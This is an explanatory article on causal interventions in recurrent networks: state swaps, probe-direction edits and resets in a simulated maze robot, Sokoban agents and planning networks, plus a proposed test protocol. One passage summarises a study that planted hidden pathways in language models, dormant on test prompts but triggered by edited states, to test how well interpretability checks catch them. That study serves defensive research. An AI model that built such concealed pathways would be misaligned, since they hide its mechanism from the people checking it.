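If A's and B's robots have exactly the same pose and door positions, loading B's hidden state into A's robot makes it a copy of B's, so it must behave the same way, apart from noise. A full swap is informative when their poses differ slightly, because it then shows whether the robot's choice follows its hidden state or its position. Carvalho and Nolfi ran the reverse test by moving their robots and leaving the internal states unchanged.

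A partial swap can test one variable at a time. If u is a direction of length 1 that encodes the variable, the edited state is

h′ = h_A + ((h_B − h_A) · u) u

This replaces the value along u in A's robot with B's value and changes nothing else. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) describe the general version, called an interchange intervention, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. It transforms the state into coordinates in which each variable has its own block of axes, replaces the values in one block, and transforms the state back.

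Editing a decoded direction doesn't require a second trial. Suppose a decoder's score for "next arm is 1" is h · p. To raise the score to at least α with the smallest possible change, Taufeeque and colleagues use

h′ = h + max(0, α − h · p) p/‖p‖²

With two units, p = (3, 4) and h = (0.2, −0.1), the score is 0.2. To raise it to 1.2, the researcher adds (0.12, 0.16) to h, which gives h′ = (0.32, 0.06). To remove the information instead, the researcher sets the score to its average over all arms. The researcher may have to repeat either edit at every step, because the network can rebuild the signal from its inputs or other units.

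A reset erases the network's memory of the past at a chosen time. The researcher can do this at home by setting all 50 activities to zero. That state would be unnatural in the middle of a corridor, so the researcher can instead load a state recorded at the same place on the first lap of another trial, before the robot had visited any arms.

The table compares two imaginary networks on the robot's third lap, after it has visited arms 1 and 3. One stores only the next arm, which is arm 4, and uses some other means to choose an arm on each lap. The other stores only the set of visited arms and picks an unvisited one at the junctions.

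| Intervention in the central corridor | Network that stores the next arm | Network that stores the visited arms |
|---|---|---|
| Swap in a state with the same visited arms but arm 2 next | Goes to 2 | No change |
| Swap in a state with 2 and 3 visited and arm 4 next | No change | Avoids 2 and 3, so it repeats 1 and misses 2 |
| Set "next arm" to 2 without changing the record | Goes to 2 | No change |
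| Remove "has visited 1" | No change | May return to 1 on this lap or a later one |
| Load a first-lap state | Goes to its usual first arm, then carries on as usual | May repeat 1 or 3 on this lap or a later one |

A network could encode both a plan for its next move and a record of its past path. Its next choice would then depend on the plan, and later choices would depend on the record. Removing the record at successive points along the lap would show when the network forms its plan, because removing it before then should change the next arm the agent chooses, while removing it afterwards should change only later choices.

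### How an intervention can mislead

An edit can put the network into a state it never reaches on its own. Suppose the natural states of two units fill a disc of radius 1. If we take the first unit's activity from the state (1, 0) and the second unit's from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, for almost any shape of the natural range, mixing coordinates this way eventually produces a state outside it. They also found that three popular editing methods shifted the internal states of real networks away from their usual distribution.

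Some of these shifts are harmless because later layers ignore them. Others activate connections that the network never uses in normal operation, so the edit can produce the predicted behaviour for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how well researchers could detect this problem. In four language models, they planted hidden pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt but could respond to edited states. Switching the pathways off showed which successful edits had relied on them.

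The distance between an edited state and its nearest natural neighbour did not help distinguish wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than the others. A better test limited the activity of later units to the range seen in natural runs with the same output, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. When the pathway pushed individual units out of their normal range, this test ranked a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and task. When every unit stayed within its range, the rate fell to between 39% and 70% in the three larger models (chance is 50%).

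Edits optimised to produce the desired answer were especially prone to use the planted pathways. A researcher who searches for a direction that makes the robot turn left may therefore find one that the robot never uses. It is safer to use directions fitted to recordings of ordinary laps, or whole states copied from real trials.

Backup copies cause the opposite error, because removing one copy of a memory may change nothing even if the network uses that memory. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found such redundancy in a network without recurrence that had learned to find cheese in a maze. Eleven of the 128 channels at one layer tracked the cheese. Setting a single activation in one of these channels often sent the agent to a chosen place, and editing all eleven worked only slightly better. Moving the cheese itself worked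 better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

A swap test by Mini and colleagues also shows why controls matter. They replaced the activity of the eleven channels with activity from another maze. This changed the agent's preferred move at a key junction in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, but also in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place.

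The robot may hold other copies of the decoded information, so a researcher could remove the decoded direction, train a new decoder on what is left, and repeat until no decoder succeeds. But each removal takes away more of the state, and the robot may start to fail for reasons unrelated to that information.

A decoded direction may also encode other variables. If a robot usually visits arm 4 on its second lap, the direction for "next arm is 4" will partly encode the lap number, and an edit along it could change the robot's choice by changing its lap count. Conditional decoding reduces this mixing because it compares laps with the same past. It also helps to check that the edit leaves the robot's speed and decoded location unchanged, and to compare its effect with that of same-sized edits in many random directions.

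### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Some of the most thorough interventions on a recurrent agent involve one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that has no built-in planning procedure. The agent has three layers of LSTM units arranged in a grid that matches the board. It updates all three layers three times before each move, and each update is called a tick.

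Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". Probes given the hidden state did far better than probes given the board, so the probes were not simply solving the puzzle themselves.

The predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. Over successive ticks, the routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes drops a route that would block the way. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks. In some puzzles, an obvious first push would seal off a corridor. The agent solved at least half of these without waiting when the corridor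 was two squares long, but needed three waiting steps to solve at least half when it was 14 squares long.

Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. At every step, they added the probe's "never" direction to the agent's activations at the squares on the short route. They also added the probe's movement direction at the first square of the long route until the agent had passed that square. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they used random directions of similar size.

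| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random direction | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random direction | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did much better than the random ones, but random edits still diverted the agent surprisingly often. For the agent's path, success rates varied widely across the five random probes, with a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points. Very strong edits worked less well, which Bush and colleagues attribute to the network being pushed into unnatural states.

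The edits changed later moves as well as the next one. Bush and colleagues marked only the first square of the long route, and the agent followed the rest. In their examples, a probe applied after four steps showed the network planning the whole detour. But the researchers suppressed the short route throughout, so the result does not show that the effect of a single edit would have lasted.

A further test used 200 puzzles that the agent never solved without time to wait. Adding the right directions let it solve many of them without waiting, so the edits could replace the extra computation.

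### Why some decodable plans seemed to have little effect

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network of the same design and tested it on harder puzzles. They measured how well each probe predicted the future using the F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. They also measured how often an edit changed the agent's behaviour as intended. In the last column, a success means that at least one of the alternative directions worked.

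| Variable | F1 | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The agent's direction was fairly easy to decode, yet editing it rarely changed what the agent did. Later work on the same network suggests that this was partly because of how the edit was made, so the result may not mean that the network plans only for boxes and merely keeps a trace of the agent's future moves. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels of the hidden state by hand. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, activity on a square indicates the direction in which a box or the agent will move from it. Editing the agent's path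 channels directly worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for edits using the probe. For boxes, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%.

Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also put weight on channels that were only correlated with the plan. They think even 53.2% is an underestimate, because the agent's own path affects its choice only when it is not pushing a box, and the test included both situations. This may also help explain why Bush and colleagues had so much success with the agent's path, since in their puzzles the agent had to walk to the boxes first.

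A selective reset gave further evidence that the network uses the path channels. Taufeeque and colleagues set the carried-over activity of chosen channels to zero and let the network recompute them from the current board. This removed anything the channels had stored but kept their normal response to the input. Resetting the 59 path channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Resetting a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference was not mainly due to the number of channels reset.

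The weights show how the network builds its plans. Some connections extend a route by one square in the direction of travel, and others let it turn. When a route hits an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along it and erases it. If two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until only one remains active. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active.

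The network also stores moves for different times separately. If one box has to cross a square before another box crosses it in a different direction, a long-term channel holds the second move until the first is done, and then a short-term channel takes over. The Sokoban results are strong evidence for a prospective code, but they don't test for a retrospective one, because the board always shows where every box is and the agent doesn't need to remember its path.

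### Networks that represent several future steps at once

A study published in October 2026 asks when a recurrent network will represent a whole future path. Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, start from recordings in which different groups of neurons represented different steps of a sequence at the same time. They propose a network called a spacetime attractor, in which each unit stands for being at a particular place after a particular number of moves. An attractor is a pattern of activity that a network settles into and returns to after a small disturbance. In this network, the patterns are whole paths. With r(δ, i) for the activity of the unit for "at place i in δ moves", the settled activity satisfies

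r(δ, i) ∝ exp(βR(δ, i)) × Σ_j A_ij r(δ−1, j) × Σ_k A_ki r(δ+1, k)

R(δ, i) is the reward available at that place and time, and β sets how much rewards count. A_ij is 1 if the agent can move from j to i and 0 otherwise. A unit is therefore active if its place will be rewarding at that moment and the agent can get there from a likely previous place and go on to a likely next one.

To test whether training would produce this solution, Jensen and colleagues trained networks of 800 units on 4-by-4 mazes. In their hardest task, the reward landscape, every square had a different random reward at every time step. The network received the full schedule during a planning phase, then made six moves without seeing it again. The best path often required passing up an immediate reward for a larger one later. Training rewarded only the correct next move and penalised large weights and high activity, so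 nothing directly required the network to represent later locations.

At the end of the planning phase, linear decoders could read the agent's location at each future step. Jensen and colleagues tested each decoder on current locations left out of its training data, so it could not succeed by learning a separate rule for each starting square. During the moves, a decoder for the location two steps ahead kept working as the agent advanced, which means the plan shifted forward by one place with each move. The networks represented the future more strongly than the past.

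The recurrent weights also matched the theory. Jensen and colleagues expressed them as connections between the directions that encode each place and time. Connections between successive time steps correlated at 0.91 with the layout of the maze, compared with 0.72 for other mazes. The control correlation is high, presumably because all the mazes share the same grid.

To test the dynamics, they gave the network two good paths, one slightly better than the other. After it had settled on the better path, they stimulated the direction for a single location on the alternative. Weak stimulation had little effect, but strong stimulation switched the decoded plan to the whole alternative path, including steps they had not stimulated. Stimulating random directions had less effect. When the stimulation stopped, the plan went back to the better path, so the trained networks had only one stable plan in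 this test. A hand-built spacetime attractor stayed with the alternative.

This is good evidence that the steps of the plan support one another. But Jensen and colleagues measured the change in the decoded plan, not in the moves the agent then made, so the Sokoban interventions are more direct evidence that a network uses the plan decoded from it.

The solution a network learns depends on the task. Networks trained with a single goal per trial, either fixed or moving, did not reliably represent future locations. They learned solutions with smaller weights, which failed in the reward landscape. Networks trained on the reward landscape could also solve the simpler tasks. The explicit code for future locations also appeared when the walls changed on every trial. Networks with too few units failed to learn the reward landscape.

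These results give little reason to expect a plan for several laps in the triple T-maze, where each reward stays in place until the robot collects it. Jensen and colleagues suggest how their theory might extend to environments that the agent changes, but they did not test this extension. A fixed routine would be a simpler way for the robot to find all four arms.

### A protocol for the triple T-maze

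The following experiment would test whether the network stores information about the robot's past path that the original decoder missed. It starts in the left return corridor, where that decoder could not tell whether the robot had come from arm 1 or arm 2.

1. **Force the past.** On the first lap, use the doors to send the robot into arm 1 or arm 2 at random. Vary its starting position slightly so that the trials are not copies of one another.
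2. **Remove clues from the body.** Halfway down the return corridor, save the hidden state, move the robot to a standard position, heading and speed, put the doors in standard positions, and restore the hidden state.
3. **Let it choose.** Open all the routes and record every arm it visits, continuing until it has entered arm 1 or arm 2 again and made several further choices.
4. **Repeat with swaps.** Run the trials again with the robot left in its own pose, once with its own hidden state and once with a state from a trial that began in the other arm. As a check, also run trials in which every robot gets the same pose and the same hidden state.

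The main measure is

M = Pr(2 before 1 | forced into 1) − Pr(2 before 1 | forced into 2)

where "2 before 1" means that the robot enters arm 2 before arm 1 once it is free to choose. A robot that never repeats an arm scores 1. A robot whose choices don't depend on its first arm scores 0, even if it strongly prefers one of the two. A negative score would mean that it tends to go back to the same arm, which also requires some trace of the past.

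With 1,000 trials for each forced arm, the 95% confidence interval for M extends at most 4.4 percentage points on either side of the estimate. If a trial takes about four laps, these trials would take roughly four hours of computing per robot for each condition, at the speed Zou and colleagues report.

In the standard pose, only the hidden state can differ systematically between the two groups. If the whole interval for M is above 0.1, the network has a memory of its past path and uses it to avoid repeats. If M is clearly above zero only when the robot keeps its own pose, the trace of the past path is in the robot's position, and swapping hidden states should make no difference. If all the robots get the same pose and hidden state, a nonzero M means the simulation is leaking information.

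If the memory exists, the researcher next tests its format. The researcher uses half of the trials to calculate the average difference between the two groups' hidden states, then swaps only that component in the other half. If this changes the robot's choices nearly as much as a full swap, the memory is in a simple format, and the original decoder probably failed because of noise or too few laps. If only the full swap changes its choices, the memory is in a format that averaging hides, such as a code that changes over time. Swaps between trials with the same first arm, and random edits of the same size, would show how much of the effect comes simply from disturbing the hidden state.

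A forced detour can then distinguish a record of visited arms from a plan. Because this is a simulation, the researcher can run the same saved state twice. Suppose a robot has just visited arm 1 and, if left alone, would go on to arms 4, 3 and 2. In the second run, the doors force it to arm 3 instead of arm 4, then let it choose freely. A robot with a record of visited arms should go to arms 2 and 4, in either order. A robot working through a stored list would go to arm 3 again, because that is the next item. A robot that chooses by its last arm would go to arm 2 and then, if its routine is a cycle, repeat arm 1 before it gets to arm 4. Its first free choice is also consistent with a record, so the test has to continue to at least the second.

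A score near zero on the return corridor would not refute a path memory, since the robot may remember only the side it came from or an older visit. The same test should therefore compare robots sent to arm 1 with robots sent to arm 3, and robots sent to arms 1 and then 3 with robots sent to arms 2 and then 3, this time standardising the pose in the central corridor. Each comparison should cover the whole sequence of later arms, because a robot's past might lead it to choose arm 4 over arm 3, which M would not detect.

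If none of these sequences depends on the forced past in the standard pose, within a margin set in advance, that robot's network does not use a memory of its path. The claim that it "must have had" one would then be wrong, even if the robot scored well. The five robots evolved separately and have different habits, so each needs its own test.
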